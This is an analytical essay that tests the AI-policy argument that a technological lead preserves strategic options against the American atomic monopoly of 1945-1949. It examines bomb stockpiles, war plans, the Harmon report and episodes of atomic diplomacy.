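# The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and the claim that a technological lead keeps options open

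## The claim that a lead keeps options open, and the four years that test it

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, from 16 July 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic device in the New Mexico desert, to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own in Kazakhstan. Historians have long disagreed about what the United States gained from it. More recently, the period has come to interest writers on strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), many of whom want the United States to keep a lead over China because, they argue, whoever leads has more choices later. A lead here means the time by which one state or company is ahead of its nearest rival in a technology. The atomic monopoly is a natural test of the argument because only one side had the weapon.

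### The monopoly in outline

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and in the 1940s making this material was the hard and expensive part. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the useful isotope, uranium-235, and separating it took enormous plants because it behaves almost identically to the rest in chemical reactions. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so engineers make it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then extract it from the intensely radioactive fuel. A bomb also needs a mechanism that brings the material together fast enough. A gun that fired one piece into another was sufficient for uranium, but plutonium required implosion, in which a shell of high explosive squeezes a ball of the metal inward. Delivering the bomb in 1945 required a specially modified B-29 bomber and an airfield within range of the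 target.

In the summer of 1945 only the United States could make atomic bombs. Its wartime bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, had cost about two billion dollars, most of which went on the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, but no plants. The German project never got a reactor running. The Soviet Union had a small laboratory under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, very little uranium, a supply of secret American documents from its spies, and the largest army in Europe. The American monopoly was complete, but the United States ended the year with only a handful of bombs.

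Eight days after the New Mexico test, President Harry Truman told Joseph Stalin at the Potsdam conference that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. American crews bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August, and on 20 August Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of the Soviet bomb project. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control, which meant placing atomic materials, plants and weapons under an international body. That August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended the sharing of atomic information even with Britain. The first Soviet reactor started up in December. In June 1948 Soviet forces blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, and the Western powers supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first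 atomic bomb that August. American aircraft detected the fallout within days, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. In January 1950 he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

### Four benefits of a lead

In its strongest form, the modern claim is that nobody yet knows what the most advanced AI will be able to do or which precautions it will require, so it would be unwise to commit to a single policy now. A state that is well ahead can postpone the commitment, then slow down if a danger appears or press on if none does, while a state that is level with its rival or behind has to respond to whatever the rival does next. This argument combines four benefits: time to be careful, bargaining power over the rival, the ability to set the rules, and protection against a rival who would close off the leader's choices. They should be considered separately because a lead might provide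 one but not another.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early statement of all four in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in its May 2026 policy paper *2028* that it wants a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese laboratories. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then took up the subject in three essays that year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he called for slower progress in AI without the loss of the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he again urged developers to slow down and insisted that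 authoritarian states must not build AI first.

One argument for a lead is that it gives developers time to be careful. Aschenbrenner thinks they may need to stop for perhaps six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control their systems. A country with a two-year lead could do that and still be eighteen months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind, so he expects it to keep racing. Anthropic describes the same pressure at lower stakes, where companies skip safety checks to release sooner and governments delay regulation for fear of losing ground. Extra time helps only if researchers can use it well. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks current models are informative, and that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly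 reduce the risk.

Once the lead is large, the argument goes, it also gives the United States bargaining power. Aschenbrenner proposes that when it becomes clear the United States will win, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if China accepts limits on the technology. Anthropic likewise holds that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large, and expects such a lead to give the United States leverage on trade and wider strategic questions too.

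Whether this works depends on how the weaker side reacts. Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders to decide they must negotiate once they know they cannot win. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They still want the United States to apply pressure by threatening to throttle trade, but to reach a mutual deal. Beijing's first response to the September essay fits their expectation better than his. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry took the essay as proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". But a public rebuff to a company executive is weak evidence of what a government would accept in private. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow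 AI Development?*, think the Chinese position may well change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. By November, Amodei was applauding White House steps towards an incident hotline with China.

The third benefit, setting the rules, could come about in different ways. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by the consultancy American Global Strategies, cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, presumably because everyone else will be using its products. Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories cannot match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, democracies will have "breathing room" in which to write the rules. Amodei's June essay proposes a coalition in which membership grows more attractive and exclusion more damaging until, ideally, every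 country joins. If some never do, he argues, the coalition still leaves democracies in the best position to contain them. The same policy is supposed to help whether or not every country joins, which is much of the appeal of keeping options open.

Aschenbrenner is blunter and wants the United States to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. He cites America's offer of help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a non-proliferation regime, and calls this the only path that has been shown to work. The dates give his argument little support. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, almost nineteen years after the monopoly ended, and the Soviet Union, by then a nuclear power with thousands of warheads, helped draft it. The treaty was a bargain between two rivals that both wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb. The Baruch Plan, which the United States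 proposed while it alone had the bomb, failed.

These writers give the most weight to protection against the rival. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a warning in Amodei's September essay that Chinese projects in the lead would be able to "militarily dominate democracies". In the extreme version of this fear, the rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to get its way against all others and stay ahead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state to build superintelligence will gain such an advantage. For someone who believes this, a lead is worth having even if it yields no extra time, deal or rules, because the rival does not have it. The atomic monopoly cannot directly test the value of denying a rival the lead, because the Soviet Union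 never led, and what Stalin would have done with a monopoly of his own is guesswork. The period can show, more modestly, whether the American lead kept Soviet policy from narrowing American choices.

Anthropic expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. If a lead eventually became permanent, as the dominance doctrine holds, its holder could take its time over everything else. In a continuing contest the holder can lose the lead, so it has only a limited time to make any choice that depends on being ahead.

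The benefits are also hard to combine, because they all draw on the same lead. A country that spends eighteen months of a two-year lead on safety work has six months left to bargain with. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, according to Bauschard's account of the September essay. His answer is to enlarge the lead. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him predicting that restrictions on China would widen it significantly over the next three to five years.

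But the restrictions may make the bargain harder to reach. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained to the Global Times that Amodei wants China's cooperation and also wants to hold China back. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has its own reasons for printing the complaint, but the complaint describes the proposal fairly. Bauschard raises the graver possibility that an overwhelming American lead would tempt Beijing to act while it still could. Aschenbrenner himself expects states to have a strong incentive to disable a rival's computing centres before the rival's lead becomes permanent, and his proposed deal is partly meant to prevent such attempts. Leads among companies also carry a risk. Amodei concedes that a leading company can do more to move the others towards better safety practice, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field.

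### What an option is worth

An option here means a course of action that its holder could take with consequences it would accept. A government may therefore have the physical means to do something terrible but no option to do it, if nobody in office would accept the consequences. Option value is the value of being able to decide later, after learning more, instead of committing now.

Amodei uses this idea explicitly to explain Anthropic's earlier policy positions. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers of AI would take, and detailed laws would probably have targeted the wrong ones. Anthropic and other safety advocates therefore backed measures to "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding regulation, but he worried that governments were already at least a year late.

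An option held for later is worth its value when used, multiplied by the chance that it will still be usable, minus the burden of holding it. Suppose a government could make a deal with its rival today that it values at 60. If it waits two years, it will know better what terms it needs, and the deal will be worth 100. The effort of staying ahead subtracts 10 from the value of waiting, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival will still be willing to sign. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, so the government should wait. If the chance is only 50 per cent, waiting is worth 40 and the government should sign now. The two choices are equal at 70 per cent.

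The numbers are invented, but the later deal is far better in both cases, so the decision depends on the chance that it will still be available. For that, the leader must still be ahead and the rival must still be willing to make a deal. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both write at length about how the United States could lose its lead, through theft, smuggled chips or complacency. They give much less space to the possibility that the lead survives and the rival refuses anyway. What the leader does while it waits also affects the chance of a later deal. If the rival concludes from the secrecy and trade restrictions protecting the lead that no deal will ever be fair, that chance may fall from 80 per cent to 50.

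Each choice that the atomic monopoly seemed to offer raises four questions. Did the option exist, in the sense that the United States had the means and its leaders could have accepted the consequences? What would the United States have lost by using it? When did it lapse? And did holding the lead make the option better or worse? The last question is the easiest to overlook, because people naturally assume that more power can only help. The third needs care too, because an option can lapse long before the lead ends, for example when the rival makes up its mind, and it can also last longer than the lead.

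### What one case can prove

If the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and still could not obtain a certain kind of concession, then a lead does not always bring such concessions. But a single case cannot show how often leads do bring them. The several episodes of 1945 to 1949 are not a large sample either, because they involve the same two governments, largely the same leaders and the same weapon.

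Causes are harder to establish than outcomes. Stalin lifted the Berlin blockade while the monopoly was still in force, and American bombs may have influenced him, but the success of the airlift and the Western counter-blockade, which was hurting the Soviet zone of Germany, may have too. Historians can test these explanations against what the participants wrote and said at the time, but American records are plentiful, while Soviet archives opened only in part, and only after 1991. Truman never used the bomb against the Soviet Union, but that does not prove he had no option to. To prove it, a historian would have to show that his advisers lacked a workable plan, or that they had one and judged the likely harm too great.

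Hindsight can also distort how we judge these decisions. Officials in 1946 did not know that the monopoly would end in August 1949, and a decision to wait that looks foolish today may have been reasonable given what they expected. Whether an option existed is a separate question from whether officials could have known about it.

Despite all this, the case carries more weight than a single case usually would, because conditions so favoured the leader. Political scientists call this a "most likely" case, one where a theory should succeed if it succeeds anywhere. In 1945 the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons and the world's largest economy, and its rival had just lost more than twenty million people in a war. If a lead failed to provide some option even then, anyone who expects a lead of a year or two to provide it needs to explain what has changed. Believers in the dominance doctrine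 have an explanation. Atomic bombs did not help anyone design better atomic bombs, but on their view, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, AI will take over AI research, and even a small lead will then grow until nobody can close it.

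## What the American atomic arsenal could do in a war

The monopoly seemed above all to give the United States the option of winning a war against the Soviet Union quickly, by destroying Soviet cities while American cities were safe from atomic attack. Whether it really had that option depended on how many bombs it owned, how many its crews could deliver, and whether the Soviet government would then give up. American officers studied these questions in secret at the time, and much of what they wrote is now public.

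### The stockpile

The United States had two atomic bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to official figures in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The 1949 figure stayed secret until 1994. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) puts the total higher, at about a hundred bombs at the end of 1948, and NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, an unofficial estimate by an American environmental group, gives 110. Different dates may explain part of the gap, since *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) places the official fifty in June 1948, when production was already rising fast.

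Of the 179 bombs that the United States built in these five years, 166 date from 1948 and 1949. In the early years the Hanford reactors were in poor condition. Oak Ridge was producing uranium-235 very well, but the only bomb design that used it was the gun type dropped on Hiroshima, which was extremely inefficient. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the bomb programme from the army in January 1947. In March its scientific advisers were urgently looking for a way to use uranium-235 in an implosion bomb, according to *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan.

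On 3 April 1947, Truman learned how small the stockpile was. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, brought him a short report that left the number of complete bombs blank because the commission thought it too secret to write down. Lilienthal told him the number aloud, and it was probably about seven. Truman also read that none of these bombs was assembled, that the civilian teams who used to assemble them had broken up, and that the military teams meant to replace them had not finished training.

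American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) cites a military estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about four hundred bombs. The 1947 stockpile was about a thirtieth of that, and even the 1949 stockpile was less than half.

### From the store to the target

A bomb in the stockpile was stored as a set of parts. The standard model of 1948, the Mark 3, was an implosion bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki, and according to Njolstad a crew of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. The commission kept the parts in the United States and would start assembling them and handing them over only on the president's order. In a war, transport aircraft would have had to carry the parts to airfields overseas. In the summer of 1948, when war seemed most likely, much of the military's cargo fleet was supplying Berlin.

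Few aircraft could carry the finished bomb. It required B-29s modified under a wartime programme code-named Silverplate, which the Nuclear Museum's *Project Silverplate* (2014) describes. Battle counts only 22 B-29s that could carry atomic bombs in 1947. Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the B-29s Truman sent to Europe during the Berlin crisis could not carry them. Strategic Air Command, which was responsible for long-range bombing, was at half strength in 1947, and in 1949 only 44 per cent of its aircraft were ready for combat.

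The bombers also needed foreign airfields, because a B-29 could not fly from the United States to the main Soviet targets and back. The planners counted on bases in Britain, Egypt and Okinawa. Many of the British runways were only 6,000 feet long, which air force officers considered too short for the B-29, and the Cairo-Suez area had only one runway longer than 7,000 feet. Air force leaders privately accepted that crews would have to fly one-way missions to hit some targets. Because the offensive relied on British bases, Washington could hardly have mounted it against the wishes of the British government.

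Crews who got through might still have missed their targets. Their maps and photographs were often out of date or wrong, and much of the air force's intelligence came from interviews with former soldiers who had fought the Soviet Union. The war planners also didn't know exactly how many bombs the United States had, because Truman refused to let them. In the plan they began in 1947, they assumed at least a hundred, about twice the number that existed in June 1948.

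### The war plans

American officers began studying a war with the Soviet Union in March 1946, in a series of papers called Pincher. Complete plans followed, each with its own code name. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, stresses that the plans were meant to win a war, and that deterrence was at best a bonus. The planners had good reason to look for a way to win, so their doubts about winning quickly are more persuasive.

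| Plan | Date | Soviet cities | Atomic bombs | Official stockpile that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pincher | 1946 | 17 priority targets | no settled number | 9 |
| Broiler | March 1948 | 24 | 34 | 50 |
| Trojan | January 1949 | 70 | 133 | 170 |
| Offtackle | December 1949 | 104 | 292 | 170 |

The dates and the bomb totals for Trojan and Offtackle come from *JCS and National Policy* (1996), Kenneth Condit's official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The other details of the plans are from Battle, who gives 147 bombs for Trojan and 220 for the first stage of Offtackle. The planners probably meant to hold the other 72 for repeat attacks.

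In all the later plans, the Western powers lost a great deal of ground at the start. Broiler predicted that Soviet armies would overrun Western Europe and the Middle East, and that the United States could not start a ground offensive to recover any of it for ten months. Meanwhile, American bombers would attack from Britain, Okinawa and a third base in Egypt or at Karachi. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the navy, objected to a slightly revised version in April 1948. He argued that it would give the Soviet Union the industry and manpower of Western Europe without a struggle, and that everything would then depend on an atomic offensive flown at extreme range against heavy opposition. He wanted to defend the Rhine, but the forces to do so did not exist.

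In May the Joint Chiefs approved Halfmoon, a revision of Broiler worked out with British and Canadian officers. They declined to make it their primary plan because Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, saw no assurance that the president would authorise the use of the bomb. That September the National Security Council only partly resolved this doubt. It told the armed forces to plan for atomic war but left the decision to use the bomb to the president.

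Trojan, approved in January 1949, was the first of these emergency plans to include a detailed programme of atomic attacks. It assigned eight bombs to Moscow and seven to Leningrad. Bombers would fly the first strike by the ninth day of the war, carrying 20 to 25 bombs. The Joint Chiefs calculated that the stockpile plus two months' production would be enough for all the planned attacks.

More bombs let the planners target more cities, but they were also losing confidence that a few blows would end a war. Njolstad writes that the first plans aimed to paralyse the enemy's will and bring about an early surrender. Offtackle provided for far more bombs, but it envisaged a return to Western Europe only after about two years, with some 41 American divisions, in an invasion much like those of the Second World War. By then the planners had an official study of what the atomic offensive would achieve.

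### The Harmon report

James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, had asked for that study in October 1948. "I do not believe that air power alone can win a war," he wrote that month, and he wanted evidence before committing billions of dollars to bombers. He asked the Joint Chiefs whether the crews could deliver the bombs and what the bombs would do to the Soviet war effort, including the will to fight. The Joint Chiefs gave the question about delivery to General Hoyt Vandenberg, who was not a neutral judge because he was the head of the air force. He assured them in December that the offensive would go as planned. They gave the question about effects to a committee of six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force.

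The committee reported on 12 May 1949, three and a half months before the Soviet test. Its paper, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), covers the opening phase of Trojan, in which bombers would attack thirty cities in the first two weeks of a war and another forty by the end of the first month, using most of the stockpile. The committee's instructions required it to assume that every bomb would reach its target area. Condit records that it also assumed a bombing error of 3,000 feet, meaning that half the bombs would fall within that distance of the aiming point.

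The officers estimated the damage in two ways. For seven industries or systems on which they had good data, they compared the locations of known plants with the area each bomb would wreck. They lacked such data for industry as a whole, so they estimated how much of the built-up area of Soviet cities the bombs would destroy or damage and assumed that factories would suffer in proportion. They expected oil refining to lose 60 to 75 per cent of its capacity, high-grade aviation fuel 70 to 95 per cent, steel 35 to 50 per cent, and electric power almost nothing. After allowing for indirect effects, they expected total industrial capacity to fall by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. They estimated that as many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the seventy cities would die and another four million would be casualties.

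The committee concluded that the attack "would not, per se, bring about capitulation". It thought most Soviet citizens would see the bombing as proof of what their government had told them about foreigners, and would become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would weaken only later, as fuel and equipment ran short. The attack would also do little to stop the Soviet bomb project, because American intelligence did not know enough about its plants to assign bombs to them.

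The predicted death toll was enormous, but it was less than a seventh of the deaths the Soviet Union had suffered between 1941 and 1945 without surrendering. The committee still called the atomic bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly, expected its early use to save many Allied lives, and urged the United States to prepare to deliver as many bombs as possible.

The committee's findings on morale were the least certain. When the Joint Chiefs forwarded the report in July, they described those findings as informed opinion on a controversial subject, and they thought that so much damage in so short a time would slow Soviet recovery considerably. The committee may have underestimated deaths, since it assumed that fires would spread only about as far as the blast damage. But it also assumed perfect delivery, which no air force had ever achieved. The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted its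 conclusions, and Holloway notes that Offtackle assumed an atomic attack would not defeat the Soviet Union.

### How many bombs might have arrived

A rough calculation shows how much the assumption of perfect delivery mattered. The rates that follow are illustrative. Start with the 133 bombs of Trojan and suppose that crews assemble and load 80 per cent of them in time. Suppose that 90 per cent of the aircraft carrying them complete the outward flight without a breakdown, that two-thirds of those survive the Soviet defences, and that three-quarters of the survivors find and hit the right place. The number of bombs delivered is then

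133 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.67 × 0.75 ≈ 48,

or about 36 per cent of the total.

Only the rate for Soviet defences has any basis in an official estimate. According to Battle, evaluators who examined Offtackle in early 1950 expected Strategic Air Command to lose a third of its bombers in a night attack and half in a daylight one. Some of those aircraft would have been lost after dropping their bombs, so the calculation probably underestimates the number of bombs dropped at that step. It may overestimate the number at other steps, because the same evaluators found that the command could support only a third of the flights that Offtackle required.

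Harmon and colleagues estimated that about 750,000 people would die if a quarter of the bombs arrived, and 1.5 million if half did. For a delivery rate of 36 per cent, interpolation gives about 1.1 million deaths and damage to roughly a tenth of the country's urban area. At the same rate, 18 of the 50 bombs in the 1948 arsenal would have arrived, and fewer than five of the 13 in the 1947 arsenal.

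With more generous rates of 95, 95, 90 and 90 per cent, 97 of Trojan's 133 bombs arrive. But the committee had assumed that every bomb would arrive, and it still concluded that they would not bring a quick victory.

### Was the monopoly a decisive advantage?

Some people who write about AI regard the monopoly as a decisive strategic advantage that the United States chose not to use. Their view has some merit, because a single aircraft could now destroy the centre of a city and the Soviet Union could not reply in kind. The weakness of the arsenal was also partly a choice. For the financial year 1950 the armed services asked for 29 billion dollars, and Truman held them to less than 15 billion. A government determined to win a war would have built more reactors, modified more bombers and trained more assembly crews. Even in peacetime, production rose from four bombs in 1947 to 123 in 1949.

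A war effort would have produced more bombs, but not at once. The first Hanford reactor took about a year to build even with the highest wartime priority, and almost another year passed before American scientists tested a plutonium bomb. An all-out programme begun at the start of 1946 might have produced the arsenal of 1949 about a year early. If Truman had waited until war broke out, his bomber crews would have fought the first year or more largely with the bombs already in store and those that existing plants could add. The planners expected to lose Western Europe in that time.

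A war would also have strained industry. The Munitions Board, which planned industrial mobilisation, studied a plan for the first two years of a war beginning in July 1949. It found that production of new aircraft would fall 40 per cent short of requirements over that period, and that the country would be short of 4.2 million workers and servicemen by the end of it. The plan also provided for 80 army divisions and almost 3,000 warships, so these shortages do not prove that the atomic offensive had to fail for lack of resources. A president could have given bombs and bombers priority over everything else, but only by sacrificing the army needed to retake Europe.

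Even with more American effort, the Soviet Union might not have surrendered. Japan surrendered after two atomic bombs, but by then it had lost most of its navy, it was under blockade, and the Soviet Union had just attacked it. The Soviet army would have been intact and probably advancing when the bombs fell. Germany is a closer comparison. Its output of essential weapons held up and even grew under conventional bombing until 1944, and the Harmon committee expected Soviet managers to repair and improvise as the Germans had, though less efficiently.

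Those who doubt the value of the monopoly may overrate the Soviet army. By one count it had 175 divisions in 1948, while the United States and Western Europe had fewer than twenty, but many Soviet divisions were far below strength. If the Soviet army had stalled short of the English Channel, the United States would have kept more of its allies and bases, and repeated atomic attacks might eventually have worn the Soviet Union down. The United States would then have won a long war on better terms than its planners feared.

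Battle calls the American arsenal of these years "a paper tiger". That is fair for 1946 and 1947 but too dismissive for 1949, when a successful attack could have killed millions of people and crippled the Soviet oil industry within a month. Even then, the arsenal was not a decisive strategic advantage. The officers best placed to judge did not expect the attack to make Stalin surrender or stop him from building a bomb.

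On this evidence, the United States could not have won a quick victory at any time during the monopoly. Until 1948 it had too few bombs, and in 1949 it had enough to carry out its plan but no good reason to think the plan would end the war. It probably could have won a long war throughout these years, but Western Europe would have been overrun and the United States would have had to invade it again. In November 1948 Truman approved a policy that ruled out starting a war with the Soviet Union, despite calls from some officers to strike first, so his government was prepared to fight such a war only if Stalin attacked. The United States had fewer than fifty bombs for most of the monopoly, and its arsenal was growing faster than ever when the Soviet test ended the monopoly.

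## Atomic threats in diplomacy: London, Iran and Berlin

The American arsenal was too small to win a quick war, but it might still have frightened Stalin into giving way, because its size was a closely guarded secret and everyone had seen what two bombs did to Japan. Coercion, or threatening another state to make it change its behavior, was also the first use of the monopoly that tempted American officials. Five weeks after Hiroshima, James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped coercion would bring results.

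### London, September 1945

The foreign ministers of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China met in London on 11 September 1945 to begin work on peace treaties with Germany's former allies. Byrnes wanted more democratic governments in Romania and Bulgaria, both under Soviet occupation. He and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, refused to discuss treaties with either country until its government changed. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Byrnes saw the bomb as a great weapon to have in his pocket at the conference. Byrnes wanted to keep that advantage and, before sailing, had begged Stimson not to recommend that Truman discuss international consultation on atomic energy, according to a State Department (1945) record of a meeting that October.

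Byrnes made no formal atomic threat in London. The closest he came was a joke at a reception. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Byrnes replied that Southerners carried their artillery in their pockets, and that he would use it if Molotov kept stalling.

Stalin sent Molotov orders by telegram, often several times a day. Pechatnov (1999), in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*, published long extracts from their exchange. Stalin was not looking for a quarrel at first, and in the first week he agreed to send Marshal Zhukov to the United States so as not to offend Truman. On Romania, however, he told Molotov on 12 September to concede nothing, and the next day he added that they need not fear a conference that ended without decisions. He also made new demands for a trusteeship over Tripolitania, in Italian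 Libya, and a share in controlling occupied Japan.

Byrnes also offered an inducement. On 20 September he proposed a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for 20 to 25 years, which ought to have appealed to a country that Germany had just invaded. Molotov was interested, but Stalin was not, because he thought the treaty would give the United States a permanent say in Europe and devalue his own alliances there. Stalin then rebuked Molotov for letting France and China join the discussions of all the treaties. On 22 September Molotov withdrew his consent to their participation, which halted work on the treaties. When Byrnes looked for a compromise, Stalin ordered "complete adamancy" and remarked that a failed conference would be a failure for Byrnes. The ministers went home in early October without even a joint statement.

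Pechatnov believes that Stalin was deliberately tough to devalue the American bomb. This is plausible, but it is an inference, since none of the London telegrams Pechatnov quotes mentions the bomb. Stalin had reason enough to hold on to Romania and Bulgaria regardless of the bomb. The telegrams do show that American pressure, whatever its source, did not move him. Neither side won concessions, Byrnes on the Balkans or Stalin on Libya and Japan.

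Byrnes had hoped that the bomb would win him concessions on other matters, but he changed his mind over the following weeks. At the October meeting he still agreed with General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, that it was too soon to discuss international cooperation, though by one account he had already concluded that the Russians were stubborn and did not scare. In December he negotiated with Molotov in Moscow over a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) show him conceding to a Soviet request that the commission report to the Security Council.

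Truman thought Byrnes had gone too far. In a letter he drafted in January, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Letter to James Byrnes*, Truman wrote that he was "tired of babying the Soviets" and wanted to keep refusing to recognise Romania and Bulgaria. A month later the United States recognised the Romanian government, which had done little more than take in two opposition politicians.

### Stalin's policy of showing no fear

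In a message to Molotov and three other colleagues in December 1945, Stalin called his approach "tenacity and steadfastness". Holloway sees the London conference as its first clear appearance. Stalin feared that the United States would use the bomb to extract concessions, and he believed that any sign of weakness would bring more pressure. He belittled the weapon in public while secretly spending enormous sums to get one. In September 1946 he told the British journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war.

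The reasoning holds even for a very frightened leader. Suppose that a concession would do Stalin 1 unit of harm and an atomic attack would do him 100. If he considers only the current demand, he should give way when he thinks refusal carries more than a 1 per cent risk of attack. But if giving way shows Washington that atomic threats work, and so brings four more demands of the same size, the concession does him 5 units of harm in total, and he should refuse unless the risk is above 5 per cent. The figures are invented, but nobody in Moscow could have thought it at all likely that Truman would bomb Soviet cities over the composition of the Bulgarian cabinet.

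Each time Stalin held out and nothing happened, he had more reason to think he could safely do so again, and Washington had less reason to expect him to give in. Truman could have restored the threat only by making it explicit, at the risk of having to carry it out. Holloway finds no explicit nuclear threat by Truman against the Soviet Union, although the bomb was a factor in relations between the two governments throughout.

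The monopoly may have made some bargains harder to reach. A Soviet concession that would have looked like ordinary diplomacy in 1944 could look like submission in 1946. Holloway argues that for this reason the bomb made Stalin less willing to compromise, though it is impossible to say how much less. Soviet delegates were equally unwilling to compromise in the United Nations talks on atomic energy, but they had other reasons to object there.

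### Iran, 1946

The Soviet withdrawal from Iran is the best candidate for a case where atomic coercion worked, largely because Truman later said it resulted from an ultimatum. British and Soviet troops had occupied the country during the war, under a treaty that required them to leave by 2 March 1946. The British left, but the Soviet government announced that some of its troops would stay until the situation was clearer. Bevin reported this breach to the British Cabinet, according to its *Cabinet conclusions on the Soviet failure to withdraw from Iran* (1946). In the northern province of Azerbaijan, Soviet forces were protecting a separatist government that they had helped set up. Stalin also wanted oil. The Wilson Center's *Reception of Prime Minister of Iran Qavam os-Saltaneh* (1946) records that he discussed both an oil concession and the troops with the Iranian prime minister, Ahmad Qavam,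 on 21 February.

In a note delivered on 6 March, Washington said that it could not "remain indifferent", a phrase that made the headline in Papers Past's *U.S. Note to Russia*, and expressed the earnest hope that the Soviet Union would withdraw its troops from Iran at once. The note set no deadline and did not mention force. On 8 March, Byrnes (1946), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Gallman)*, told the embassy in London to inform Bevin, in strict confidence, that the United States would take the matter to the Security Council if the note failed. On 24 March Moscow announced that its troops would leave, and they were out by early May.

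Truman's version first appeared six years later, on 24 April 1952, when he told reporters that he had once sent Stalin an ultimatum to get out of Iran. He was defending his seizure of the steel industry at the time. In the transcript (Truman Library, 1952), he places the event in 1945, before the Potsdam conference, until his press secretary corrects him. He said the message had set a day for the troops to leave, but he would not release it. Later that day a White House spokesman said there had been no formal ultimatum, only the note of 6 March.

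*Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis* (Thorpe, 1978) traces how the story nevertheless grew. In his memoirs of 1956, Truman wrote that he had told Byrnes to send Stalin a blunt message after the March note. A year later he claimed to have let Stalin know that American ground, sea and air forces were preparing to move. In 1960 he added that Averell Harriman, the outgoing ambassador in Moscow, had been given the message to deliver. Neither Harriman, who had been travelling home through Asia at the time, nor George Kennan, who was running the embassy, could remember it, and Kennan did not see how Truman could have sent it. State Department historians searched their own files and those of the Defense Department, and reported in 1969 that they had found no trace of an ultimatum. Several of the department's most senior officials from 1946 could not confirm that there had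 been one.

Thorpe calls the ultimatum a myth, and the evidence strongly supports him. The people who would have handled such a message could not recall one. Thorpe allows that Truman may honestly have confused putting American troops on alert with telling Stalin about the alert.

Even in his own versions of the story, Truman did not mention the atomic bomb. In 1952 he credited the mobilised army and navy of the time, which suited his argument for rearmament. The atomic threat comes from Senator Henry Jackson, who said he had heard the story from Truman. In Jackson's account, retold in TIME's *Good Old Days*, Truman told the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, that the United States would drop the bomb unless the troops were out within 48 hours. No document supports this either.

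In *Joseph V. Stalin to Ja'far Pishevari*, Stalin (1946) explained the withdrawal to the leader of the Azerbaijani separatists, who felt betrayed. He wrote that Soviet troops in Iran gave the British an excuse to keep theirs in Egypt, Syria, Indonesia and Greece, and the Americans an excuse to stay in China, Iceland and Denmark. He did not mention the bomb or any ultimatum. This silence proves little, because he would hardly have admitted to a disappointed client that he had backed down out of fear. But his stated argument fits the pressure that the Americans are known to have applied, which was public and legal.

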